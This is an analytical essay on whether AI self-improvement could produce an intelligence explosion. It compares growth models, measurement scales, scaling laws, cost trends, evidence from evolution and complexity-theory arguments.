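The computer scientist Aaron Roth gives a cleaner version of Naam's argument in *Takeoff Speed*, a LessWrong post. In his model, research R accumulates at a rate equal to the system's intelligence I, and intelligence is some function of the research done so far. This is the equation dC/dt = W with W = I. Since R is a running total, no AI has to start from scratch, and the model doesn't produce Naam's ceiling.

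The results therefore match the earlier table of costs, with exponential growth if I = R and linear growth if I = √R (Naam's quadratic difficulty). Roth points out that growth is only polynomial if I = R<sup>1−ε</sup> for any ε above zero, however small. An exponential explosion would therefore require AI research to be one of the rare activities with no diminishing returns at all, which Roth thinks unlikely.

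Polynomial growth can still be fast. With ε = 0.1, intelligence grows as (1 + t/10)⁹, so it reaches 512 times its starting level at t = 10 and more than two billion times that level at t = 100.

A commenter on the post questions whether I = R is the natural baseline. Each clever trick might make a system 10% more efficient instead of adding a fixed amount, in which case constant effort would keep doubling efficiency. The total effort needed to reach a given level of efficiency would then grow only as the logarithm of that level, and growth in Roth's model would reach a singularity. Roth conceded that linear feedback is more plausible if breakthroughs multiply efficiency rather than add to it, and said this simple point hadn't come up in writing the post.

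### Adding capital to the model

The same commenter's more damaging objection is that Roth's model leaves out capital. In ordinary growth models, output is physical capital (such as computers) multiplied by a technology factor, and society can spend that output on more capital or more research. The commenter says that in such a model *any* positive power of R gives a singularity, even if diminishing returns are severe.

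To see why, let I = √R again, and let the machines put half of their output into research and half into building more machines. If the stocks of research and machines both start at 1, they stay equal, so at intelligence level I there are I² machines, each producing I, for a total output of I³. The I³ in the table therefore follows from Naam's own quadratic difficulty once the machines can build more machines, without any special assumption about clever copies.

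The unit of time is how long the starting machines take to produce output worth as much as themselves. Half of the output goes to research, so the singularity comes at t = 4, twice as late as in the table. If difficulty rises very steeply, with I = R<sup>0.1</sup>, it comes at t = 20. If the unit is one year, the singularity comes after 4 years in the first case and 20 in the second, which fits the commenter's guess that having to build machines would stretch an explosion from weeks to years.

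Even exponential difficulty is less of a barrier here. If I = log R, research follows Ord's rule A log A, growing faster than exponentially but without reaching a singularity, and intelligence grows exponentially. But raising I from 1 to 20 requires about 180 million times as many machines. The model also assumes that twice as many machines can always make twice as much of everything, including machines, and the commenter expects the acceleration to last only until energy and raw materials run short.

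The "Hard Intelligence Hypothesis", also from LessWrong, comes closer than Naam does to a complete argument. It conjectures that intelligence is hard relative to itself, meaning roughly that the difficulty of designing better minds rises faster than the ability of those minds to design. This is a claim about both C and W, and if it is true, better designs alone can't cause a runaway. The post proposed a test in which each AI gets the same fixed time to build the most capable successor it can, and ability is tracked from one generation to the next. An AI may count as its own successor, so ability never falls, which avoids Naam's original 70% problem. But the proposal deliberately excludes extra computing power, so the loop through capital could still run away even if the hypothesis is true. The author later gave up on the formal framework without having measured anything.

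Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also excludes capital and covers only software. Its returns to research, r, already account for rising difficulty, and progress still accelerates whenever r is above 1.

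## Which unit of intelligence the cost function uses, and when it matters

Naam's argument assumes that a mind of intelligence 2 is more than twice as hard to create as a mind of intelligence 1. This premise is neither true nor false until someone specifies what the numbers measure, and there is no agreed scale on which one mind is "twice as intelligent" as another. Benchmarks can rank AI systems, but the essay *General capability* points out that rankings alone can't show how many times better one system is than another, or whether progress is speeding up.

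### The same progress on three scales

Chess has clearer scales than most activities. One standard model gives each player a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. Ord notes that the familiar Elo rating is just the logarithm of this strength. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so (ignoring draws) a program that improves steadily looks like this:

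| Elo rating | Strength | Games won against a 2,000-rated player |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 2,400 | 10 | 91% |
| 2,800 | 100 | 99% |
| 3,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

If each row takes a decade, the program's rating rises linearly and its strength grows exponentially, while its win rate hardly changes after the second decade. Ord complains that papers call progress in chess merely linear when they could equally well call it exponential.

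The cost function changes shape in the same way. If each extra 400 points multiplies the total research required by ten, C is exponential in the rating but linear in the strength. In terms of the win rate p, C is proportional to p/(1 − p), which grows without limit as p approaches 100%. Anyone who argues that intelligence has an exponential cost therefore has to say which scale they mean.

The loop doesn't depend on this choice, because the equation dC/dt = W contains no unit of intelligence. Suppose AI research required chess skill, and each extra 400 rating points multiplied the work supply, W, by 100. The same 400 points multiply the research total, C, by ten, so W would rise as C², and growth would be singular whether skill was measured in ratings or in strengths.

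### What a logarithm changes

Ord proves a general version of this. Two measures count as "similar" if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. If one of them has a singularity, so does the other, at the same date. Strength and rating are similar because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound, just more slowly. In the chess example, if the research total starts at 1 and the singularity comes at t = 1, strength reaches 1,000 at t = 0.999, when the rating has gained only 1,200 points, but both become infinite at t = 1.

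Whether growth is exponential or faster than exponential depends on the scale. Under Ord's rule A log A, for example, A grows double exponentially, log A grows exponentially, and the logarithm of log A grows linearly. A singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale. If dA/dt = A (log A)², then B = log A obeys dB/dt = B², so B still reaches infinity in finite time.

Reports that AI progress is accelerating are hard to interpret because the result depends on the unit of measurement. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The research group Epoch AI takes the logarithm of this horizon to put it on a roughly linear scale. On the raw scale, steady exponential growth would count as acceleration. Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.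 The best score on that index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, while the logarithm of the time horizon began to rise 40% faster that October.

More recently, METR found that Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in one. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, explains this as scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. If points near the top of the index are easier to gain, part of that speedup comes from the scale. But a smooth change of scale can't remove a sudden break in a trend, because it multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor. It can only hide or create a gradual acceleration.

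The value of a threshold also depends on the unit. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. If Epoch made each point twice as large, the threshold would be about 30%, with no change in AI itself.

### When an infinite score means very little

The win rate in the chess example isn't similar to the other two measures. When strength and rating become infinite, it merely reaches 100%.

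Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. If an AI system makes errors at a constant rate and fails once every 10 hours on average, it gets through a one-hour task without error about 90% of the time. At 100 hours between failures this rises to 99%, and at 1,000 hours to 99.9%. The time between failures can therefore go to infinity on some date while accuracy only reaches 100%. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, which means that it comes from the scale used to measure something and would disappear on another scale.

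The test for a singularity in the research total assumes that no finite amount of research produces unlimited intelligence. That assumption is false if intelligence is measured by something like mean time between failures, because a program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe has an infinite mean time between failures and took little research to write.

The time horizon is a measure of the same kind. Ord argues that if it became infinite, AI systems would do the kinds of computer tasks in METR's benchmark with perfect reliability, at any length. They might still be worse than people at learning on the job, learning from few examples or being creative. An infinite horizon also wouldn't by itself make the self-improvement loop faster, because the horizon measures the length of the tasks a system can handle rather than how quickly it works.

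A bounded scale can mislead in the other direction. Hutter uses a formal measure of intelligence that runs from zero to one, with a theoretical agent called AIXI at the top. At face value, this rules out an explosion. Yet the last row of the chess table adds less than one percentage point to the win rate while multiplying strength by ten, and Hutter allows that a tiny advantage near the top might decide which agent survives or holds power. Hutter also shows how easily rescaling can create a singularity on paper. If a chess program's intelligence I rises steadily until it reaches a maximum of 1, then 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity at the same moment. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible in that case and that no real explosion would have occurred.

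### More researchers, faster researchers and better researchers

Many models of the self-improvement loop use efficiency to avoid measuring intelligence, so they describe an explosion in the supply of AI labour. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, since AI systems could also research how to make themselves more intelligent.

Inferring growth in intelligence from growth in efficiency requires a further assumption. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* states that explosive growth in the quality of algorithms gives explosive growth in the number of AIs, but gives explosive growth in intelligence only if intelligence rises without limit as effective training compute rises. Ord doubts that it does, because much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and unlimited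 computing power might not produce much skill on other problems. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for the possibility that efficiency accelerates while capabilities approach a limit.

Hutter separates speed from intelligence with a thought experiment about a society of minds that live in a simulation.

- If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their world equally, they notice nothing, except that the world outside seems to slow down. They do more in each outside year but are no cleverer.
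- If it speeds up only the minds, they can think longer about each thing they observe. Their decisions get better, though probably only up to a limit that depends on how much information they have.
- If it pays for more minds, each one is still limited by its own share of the computing power. The society may invent things faster, but Hutter sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

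Hutter adds that dogs are more intelligent than worms, not just faster. The boundary between speed and intelligence is still blurry, because some algorithms give better answers when they have longer to run.

The first kind of speed-up supplies the research that a self-improvement loop needs, because a society that runs ten times as fast does ten years of research in one. So a loop could run away without anyone becoming more intelligent in Hutter's sense, provided that the minds it starts with are good enough to make all the discoveries it needs. This condition is not visible in the work supply W, which is measured in standard researchers, so that two mediocre researchers are equivalent to one who does twice as much as either. In a research note from METR (2026), two of the economists behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues say that the effect of greater capability on the pace of algorithmic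 progress is the most uncertain relationship in their model.

### Whether a million average researchers can replace one outstanding one

Tadepalli argues that if research labour is a single quantity, some number of first-year computer science students must together be able to do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and replaces the single quantity with a list of research tasks. Capability, α, is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much output AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing power.

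The tasks complement each other. How easily more work on one can make up for less work on another depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. Below 1, the scarcest kind of work limits the whole. If L researchers can do everything and a much larger number X can do only the share α, research output is

R = [α<sup>1/σ</sup> X<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − α)<sup>1/σ</sup> L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

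In the model X stands for AI labour, but the formula works equally well for average human researchers. With one outstanding researcher, so that L = 1, it gives these outputs, as multiples of what that person could do alone:

| Average researchers | They can do 90% of tasks | They can do 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 207 | 959 |
| 1,000,000 | 363 | 92,000 |
| Unlimited | 367 | 134,000 |

A million average researchers greatly help the outstanding one. But if L is zero, output is zero no matter how many average researchers there are. They can replace the outstanding researcher only if they can do every essential task.

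People disagree about whether AI research contains such tasks. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, reports both sides. Naam argues that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which AI has done best, where great persistence finds results that people had missed, and he points to the Millennium Prize problem that AI solved in 88 hours. That result is strong evidence that persistence can do work that once required rare talent, especially on problems like proofs, where a computer can pick out the one attempt in a million that succeeded. Choosing which expensive experiment to run next is harder to check, so a million opinions about it may be little more useful than a few good ones.

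### The efficiency leg and the capability leg

Tadepalli puts this research output into Jones's equation, with fixed numbers of human researchers and computers. As the level of AI technology, A, rises, efficiency grows as A<sup>η</sup> and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks as A<sup>−μ</sup>. Growth is then singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- the efficiency leg, λη > β
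- the capability leg, λμ > (1 − σ)β

The table of researchers shows why neither greater efficiency nor greater capability is enough alone. Greater efficiency is like moving down a column. Output rises towards a ceiling of L/(1 − α)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>, because the people doing the remaining tasks limit it. Greater capability is like moving along a row. With 1,000 average researchers and one outstanding one, output can never pass 1,001, because automating more tasks spreads the same workforce over more work.

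Dividing through gives two returns, r<sub>E</sub> = λη/β and r<sub>C</sub> = λμ/((1 − σ)β), and both must be above 1. The technology level A has no natural unit, but the choice of unit doesn't affect the returns. For example, measuring technology by A² instead would halve η, μ and β, leaving both ratios unchanged.

To estimate r<sub>E</sub>, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff at leading AI companies. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives 1.07. The staff figure is fairly reliable, but the efficiency figure is an average of four estimates that differ by a factor of more than ten. The most heavily weighted estimate is based on the falling price of achieving a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, and would give 1.4 by itself. The lowest counts only improvements that help small and large models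 equally, and would give 0.1.

Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from time horizons, assuming AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Tadepalli uses the spread of task lengths in METR's benchmark to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. Counting only the 46% of horizon growth that comes from better software, Tadepalli gets an r<sub>C</sub> of 3.45.

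That estimate is less secure than it looks, because the spread of long tasks comes from only 15 tasks of more than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours. Fitting the same curve to everything above one hour would cut r<sub>C</sub> to about 1.4. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, and setting it to zero (no substitution between tasks) would alone cut r<sub>C</sub> to about 1.4. Both changes together would cut it to about 0.5.

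Tadepalli draws 200,000 combinations of inputs from the plausible ranges. The efficiency leg holds in 56% of them, the capability leg in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence. The finding that efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the draws is firmer. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

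The objection about Radford still partly applies to the model, because quality and quantity remain interchangeable within a single task. An AI with better judgement about research directions than any human counts only as more efficient at that task, so the model leaves out an explosion caused by superhuman judgement, as Tadepalli acknowledges.

It also assumes that the share of human-only tasks keeps shrinking towards zero as time horizons grow. Ord's doubts about time horizons apply to this assumption. If 1% of research consists of work that no benchmark of this kind captures, and AI never learns to do it, capability stops at 99% and growth can't be singular. Research output could still rise to 134,000 times what the human researchers could produce alone if σ is 0.61, but only to 100 times if σ is zero.

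## What known cost curves look like: models, benchmarks and brains

The best-measured cost curve in AI links the computing power used to train a language model to how badly the model predicts text. It shows how much a developer gains by buying more computers without discovering anything new. It leaves out the cost of discovery, so it isn't the total cost function C(I).

### What ten times the computing power buys

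A language model gives a probability to every word fragment, or token, that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so lower is better. Text is partly unpredictable, which puts a floor under the loss. Above the floor, the loss L follows a power law in training compute F:

L = L<sub>min</sub> + aF<sup>−α</sup>

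*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) puts the floor at 1.9 and finds α = 0.093 for small models. If a model has a loss of 2.9, or 1.0 above the floor, ten times as much compute cuts that excess by 19%, to 0.81. The typical probability the model assigns to the right token rises from 5.5% to 6.7%, and at the floor it would be 15%. Halving the excess takes about 1,700 times as much compute.

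Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made these laws well known in 2020 and advised developers to use most of any extra compute for bigger models and relatively little for more data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues report that later researchers traced the 2020 mistake partly to testing small models and leaving some parameters out of the count. They estimate that the correction alone cut the compute needed at the scale of 2023 models by a factor of 3.7. The 2022 paper also found a steeper curve, with α = 0.154, on different data. At that rate, ten times the compute cuts the excess loss by 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute.

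Recent work measures what models can do as well as how well they predict. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Among models that share a training recipe, the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. They also found that each extra unit of score goes with a time horizon about 40 times as long. Combining their two fits gives the last two rows of this table:

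| Measure | Effect of ten times the training compute | Compute needed to reach a given level |
|---|---|---|
| Loss above the floor | Falls by 19% to 30% | Rises as a power of 1/loss, between 6.5 and 10.8 |
| Capability score | Rises by 0.39 | Rises exponentially with the score |
| Time horizon | Becomes about 4 times as long | Rises as the 1.6 power of the horizon |

The time horizon figure is rough because it depends on three families of Meta's LLaMA models, whose slopes differ enough to put the multiplier anywhere between 2.8 and 5.5. But although both rows describe the same models, cost grows exponentially with the score and as a modest power of the time horizon.

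Since late 2024, developers have also spent heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at problems, and on letting models reason for longer before they answer. The returns look similar. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) discusses Ord's reading of two charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1. Using 100 times as much compute for reasoning raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. Ord infers that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from reasoning. Epoch AI replies that the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that a better training algorithm has more than doubled the slope in a smaller experiment. The 10,000-fold figure is therefore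 a weak guide to how much compute reinforcement learning needs now.

### Thorstad's argument from linear gains

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses curves like these to argue against a singularity. Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which needn't involve anything infinite. One of Thorstad's arguments is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power.

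The main evidence comes from a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. Thorstad reports that in each field computing power rose exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. If intelligence grows only linearly when computing power grows exponentially, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

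But whether growth is linear depends on the unit, since linear growth in chess or Go ratings is exponential growth in playing strength. Thorstad invited critics to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and said that nobody had. METR published one, the time horizon, the following year. According to Chan and colleagues, it doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

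This reply works better for some measures than for others. An extra day of warning before a storm is useful in itself, so a forecaster can't turn slow progress into fast progress by exponentiating the number of days. The time horizon may not measure intelligence either. Thorstad is right that anyone who says intelligence grows in proportion to hardware has to explain what that means.

A better reply is that the self-improvement loop depends on research, and extra computers can supply more of it without making any single mind much smarter. Suppose a mind's research ability is the natural logarithm of its computing power. A single mind with a million units of computing power has an ability of about 14. The same computers could run 100,000 minds on ten units each, with an ability of only 2.3 per mind but a total of 230,000. Ten times as many computers would run ten times as many of these minds,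 so the work supply W grows in proportion to computing power even though intelligence grows only as its logarithm.

This assumes that many lesser minds can replace a better one, which Tadepalli's example of Alec Radford puts in doubt. Thorstad's evidence matters most if they can't, because self-improvement would then require concentrating computing power in a few very good minds, and the fields in the survey suggest that the resources needed for this grow quickly.

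### The falling price of a fixed level

Matching an earlier model's performance gets cheaper every year. Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025) at Epoch AI, in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, tracked the cheapest model that could match a given score on each of six benchmarks. The price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the score. In March 2023, for example, GPT-4 answered 33% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, the small model Phi 4 answered 53% correctly and cost 12 cents per million tokens. They estimate that the price of matching GPT-4 on these questions fell 40-fold per year. The steepest falls came in the last year of their data, so they were unsure whether such rapid falls would continue.

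Price per token is a poor measure of cost for reasoning models, which may use far more tokens on each question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the total cost of running a benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. This may also differ from the earlier study's result partly because prices fell unusually fast when the technology was new. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, the paper attributes about a threefold fall per year to better algorithms.

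Later figures are in the same range or somewhat higher. In an example from Epoch AI, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold, or fivefold at an annual rate. Epoch AI puts the general trend at 5- to 10-fold a year. It no longer regards its own figures from 2025 as ideal evidence, because they leave out reasoning models and developers may have trained too closely to the benchmarks. In September 2026, Roodman and Bye at Epoch AI estimated that the cost was falling 13-fold a year.

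Fortune (2026) reports that American businesses paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens, down 41% from a peak of $1.15 in March, according to data from the payments company Ramp. The share of their usage that went to frontier models also fell, from 53% in early August to 45% by September. Some of the price drop may therefore come from customers choosing weaker models, so it doesn't show how fast the price of a fixed level of capability fell.

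Meanwhile, *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running frontier models on the benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending.

### How one cost can rise while the other falls

METR (2026) distinguishes between comparing AI agents by the score they reach at a high level of spending and comparing them by the spending they need to reach a fixed score. The second measure has no finite value until a model can reach the score. A chart of falling prices therefore starts only after someone has first paid to reach that score, and leaves out most of the cost of getting there.

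Training costs show how the two trends fit together. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given score falls about sixfold a year. That is one halving every four and a half months or so, and it is the source of the 4.5-month first doubling in the example from Chan and colleagues. The best score available rises by about 0.55 units a year. With unchanged algorithms, a gain of that size would take about 26 times as much compute. If these rates hold, the compute for each level, relative to today's best model, looks like this:

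| Level of capability | With today's algorithms | With algorithms one year from now | With algorithms two years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's best model | 1 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Best model one year from now | 26 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Best model two years from now | 700 | 120 | 20 |

The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls along each row. But developers at the frontier move down the diagonal, from 1 to 4.5 to 20, because they train more capable models with both better algorithms and more compute. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar growth rate, with the compute of the largest training runs rising fivefold a year. Reaching the level of two years from now would take 35 times as much compute without the better algorithms as with them.

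In the self-improvement loop, a threefold fall in the cost of running AI at a fixed level of capability lets a developer run three times as many AI researchers on the same computers. Copies of the newest model cost more to run, so a developer who always wants the best researchers gets fewer of them. This supports Naam's claim that a more capable mind takes more computing power, although the developer can still give easy work to older, cheaper models.

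The sixfold estimate also gives a rough idea of C(I). At fixed compute, better algorithms add about 0.3 units of score a year, which corresponds to tripling the time horizon. If cumulative research grows about 2.4-fold a year, Tadepalli's figure for research staff, then C grows exponentially with the score but slightly less than proportionally with the time horizon. This calculation ignores the staff's growing stock of computers for experiments, so it probably understates the labour that discovery required.

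### How far better algorithms depend on more computers

The sixfold figure is uncertain, with a range across the three LLaMA families from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Ho and colleagues are most suspicious of the newest family, which gives the highest estimate. The other two give fourfold and fivefold. They also assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but they had too little data to test this.

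Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues later looked for the sources of that gain by putting older components back into small modern language models and measuring how much extra compute they then needed. Most changes had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9.

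Most of the missing gain appeared in comparisons across different scales. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has a steeper scaling curve than the LSTM, the older design it replaced, so its advantage grows with the size of the training run. The estimated advantage is 77-fold at 2017 budgets and 352-fold at 2023 budgets, even though the 2023 figure assumes an early transformer recipe. All the improvements studied come to about 3,360-fold at the 2023 scale, and 88% of that (measured in logarithms) comes from the switch to transformers and the corrected balance between model size and data. In very small training runs, the total is only about 20-fold.

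A developer can record steady algorithmic progress without having any new ideas. Suppose a company trains the same kind of transformer every year on a growing budget. Its models' efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all relative to the previous year's transformer.

The factor of 700 that Cunningham and colleagues give for matching GPT-2 fits this explanation. It works out to about 2.5-fold a year over seven years, well below the sixfold estimate for more recent and much larger models. Scale may not explain the whole gap, because the first figure measures prediction and the second measures benchmark scores.

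The largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and a small error in the measured slope becomes a large one when extrapolated to the scale of 2023. The experiments also leave out reasoning and most improvements in data. Still, they are a reason to expect less from a loop that improves only software. If the number of computers stopped growing, gains that appear only at larger scales would stop too, and researchers might miss some good ideas that look unimpressive in small trials.

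### What evolution paid for human brains

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the evolution of human brains as evidence about how hard intelligence is to improve. Animals had brains for more than 500 million years before the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, about six or seven million years ago. In the time since then, which is roughly 1% of the total, brains in the human line about tripled in size while keeping much the same basic plan, and the result was a species that could build spacecraft.

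The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection doesn't get better at designing brains as the brains improve.
2. If each improvement had needed exponentially more search than the one before, progress would have slowed to a crawl as brains approached the human level.
3. It did not. Brains kept growing, and the last stretch brought the largest gain in what their owners could do.
4. So the difficulty of improving a mind can't have risen very steeply over that range.

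For evolution, W in the growth equation is constant, so the speed of progress depends only on C′. In this respect, evolution is better evidence than the chip industry, which kept up its pace by hiring more researchers.

But W may not have been constant. Yudkowsky allows that selection for intelligence could have become stronger. A slightly cleverer individual may gain much more in a group with language, tools and politics than in one without them. Brains could then have improved faster even if each improvement was harder to find.

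The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the subject with Yudkowsky in 2008, credits culture with most of what humans have achieved beyond chimpanzees. People can copy one another's discoveries well enough for the discoveries to accumulate, and chimpanzees mostly can't. People had brains of about the modern size for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. On this view, a modest change in the brain let people start accumulating discoveries, and most of the gap came from thousands of generations building on earlier work. AI systems already learn from what people have written, so they can't get the same jump by starting to use human culture.

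Yudkowsky's side can reply that culture needs a brain that can use it, since a chimpanzee raised among people still doesn't learn algebra. That is true, but it shows only that the gain required the brain, not that the brain produced all of it. A small change that crosses a threshold can have a very large effect once, but that is little evidence of what the next small change would do.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a related objection in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so large, easy improvements in that ability remained possible. When selection began to favour something close to that ability, progress was fast. AI developers already select for useful abilities, including the ability to do AI research, so they are less likely to have missed such easy gains.

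The philosopher David Chalmers makes a similar argument from differences between people. Turing could design a computer and an average person could not, so a small difference in ability seems to make a large difference to what someone can design. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Many people more intelligent than Turing also couldn't have designed a computer, so the difference in *design* ability between Turing and an average person may have been large.

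Thorstad's objection to relying on one part of the curve also applies to the evidence from evolution, which ends at the human level. Human brains could have stopped getting bigger without intelligence suddenly becoming harder to improve, because a brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Data centres have neither limit, so the size at which human brains stopped growing is weak evidence of a ceiling for machines.

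## Whether designing a better mind is a combinatorially hard search

The record of evolution stops at the human level, so it doesn't show what it would cost to design minds beyond that. Some critics of the singularity think computer science can. They think designing a better mind is like a puzzle that can only be solved by working through a huge number of possibilities. If so, the total cost function C(I) would rise exponentially, and a self-improving AI would soon need more research than it could supply.

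### Search spaces and hard problems

A search space is the set of all candidates that might solve a problem. Suppose a host is choosing among three guests, on these conditions:

1. At least one of Ann, Bob and Cat comes.
2. If Ann comes, Bob comes too.
3. Bob and Cat don't both come.
4. If Cat comes, Ann or Bob comes too.
5. If Ann and Bob both come, so does Cat.

There are eight possible guest lists, and the only one that works is Bob alone. Each extra guest doubles the number of lists, so 30 guests allow about a billion and 300 allow about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But checking a proposed list is still easy, because the host only has to go through the conditions once.

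An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying every guest list takes exponential time, since one more guest doubles the number of lists. But a problem with a huge number of possible answers can sometimes be solved without trying them all. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* is checking whether two numbers share a factor greater than 1. Two 100-digit numbers have far too many possible factors to try, but Euclid's algorithm gives the answer in at most 500 divisions.

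P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" answer has a solution that an algorithm can *check* in polynomial time. The guest-list problem, which computer scientists call satisfiability, is in NP. It is also NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, which would mean that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

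Describing hard problems as ones that need "brute force" can be misleading, because a problem can be hard without being nearly as hard as the size of its search space suggests. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) describes a challenge to split a 193-digit number into two 97-digit primes, which took 80 processors five months. The solvers used an algorithm that exploits the structure of whole numbers, and factoring was still slow. They could not have checked the possibilities one by one, which is how the article says all current methods work. The job took about 33 years of processor time, enough to test perhaps 10<sup>18</sup> candidates at a billion per second, and there are more than 10<sup>94</sup> primes of that length.

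### How a hard search could block a singularity

Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

1. A design for a mind consists of a very large number of choices, so the number of possible designs is astronomical.
2. Designs that are better than the current one are rare, and they become rarer as the current one improves.
3. No shortcut finds them, so a designer has to try a large share of the candidates.
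4. Each further level of intelligence therefore takes many times as much work as the one before.

If better designs became ten times rarer at each level, for instance, each search would take ten times as many trials as the one before. Naam makes a short version of this argument when he appeals to NP-hard problems.

*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a LessWrong post, compares intelligence to a searchlight. A brighter light reaches further, but the distance to the next discovery may grow by more than the reach does. The analogy fairly describes the balance between the work each discovery requires and the work available. It also shows that the four steps are incomplete, because they cover the distance to the next discovery but not the light's reach.

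The first step is certainly true. The second is probably true, though nobody has measured how quickly better designs become rarer. Most of the dispute is about the third.

### McDermott's theorem

In *The Singularity*, a 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers restates an earlier argument for an intelligence explosion. It holds that human-level AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, which will lead to AI as far beyond the cleverest people as people are beyond mice. The first step relies on an "extendible method", a way of making AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. According to *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence*, a LessWrong reference page, programming may be such a method because all known software seems improvable.

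In *Theorem (informal statement)*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012) replied that no method is extendible in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. Under his demanding formal definition, each round of improvement must produce a program that can solve, in polynomial time, *every* solvable case of an NP-complete problem (one that is both in NP and NP-hard) up to a certain size, and that size must keep growing.

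For guest lists, version 1 of the program might handle every case with 10 guests, version 2 every case with 20, and so on. This would imply P = NP, provided that the improvements don't take too long, because anyone with a 300-guest problem could run the method up to version 30 and use that version to find the list. The whole procedure would take polynomial time, and most computer scientists think no algorithm can solve this problem that fast.

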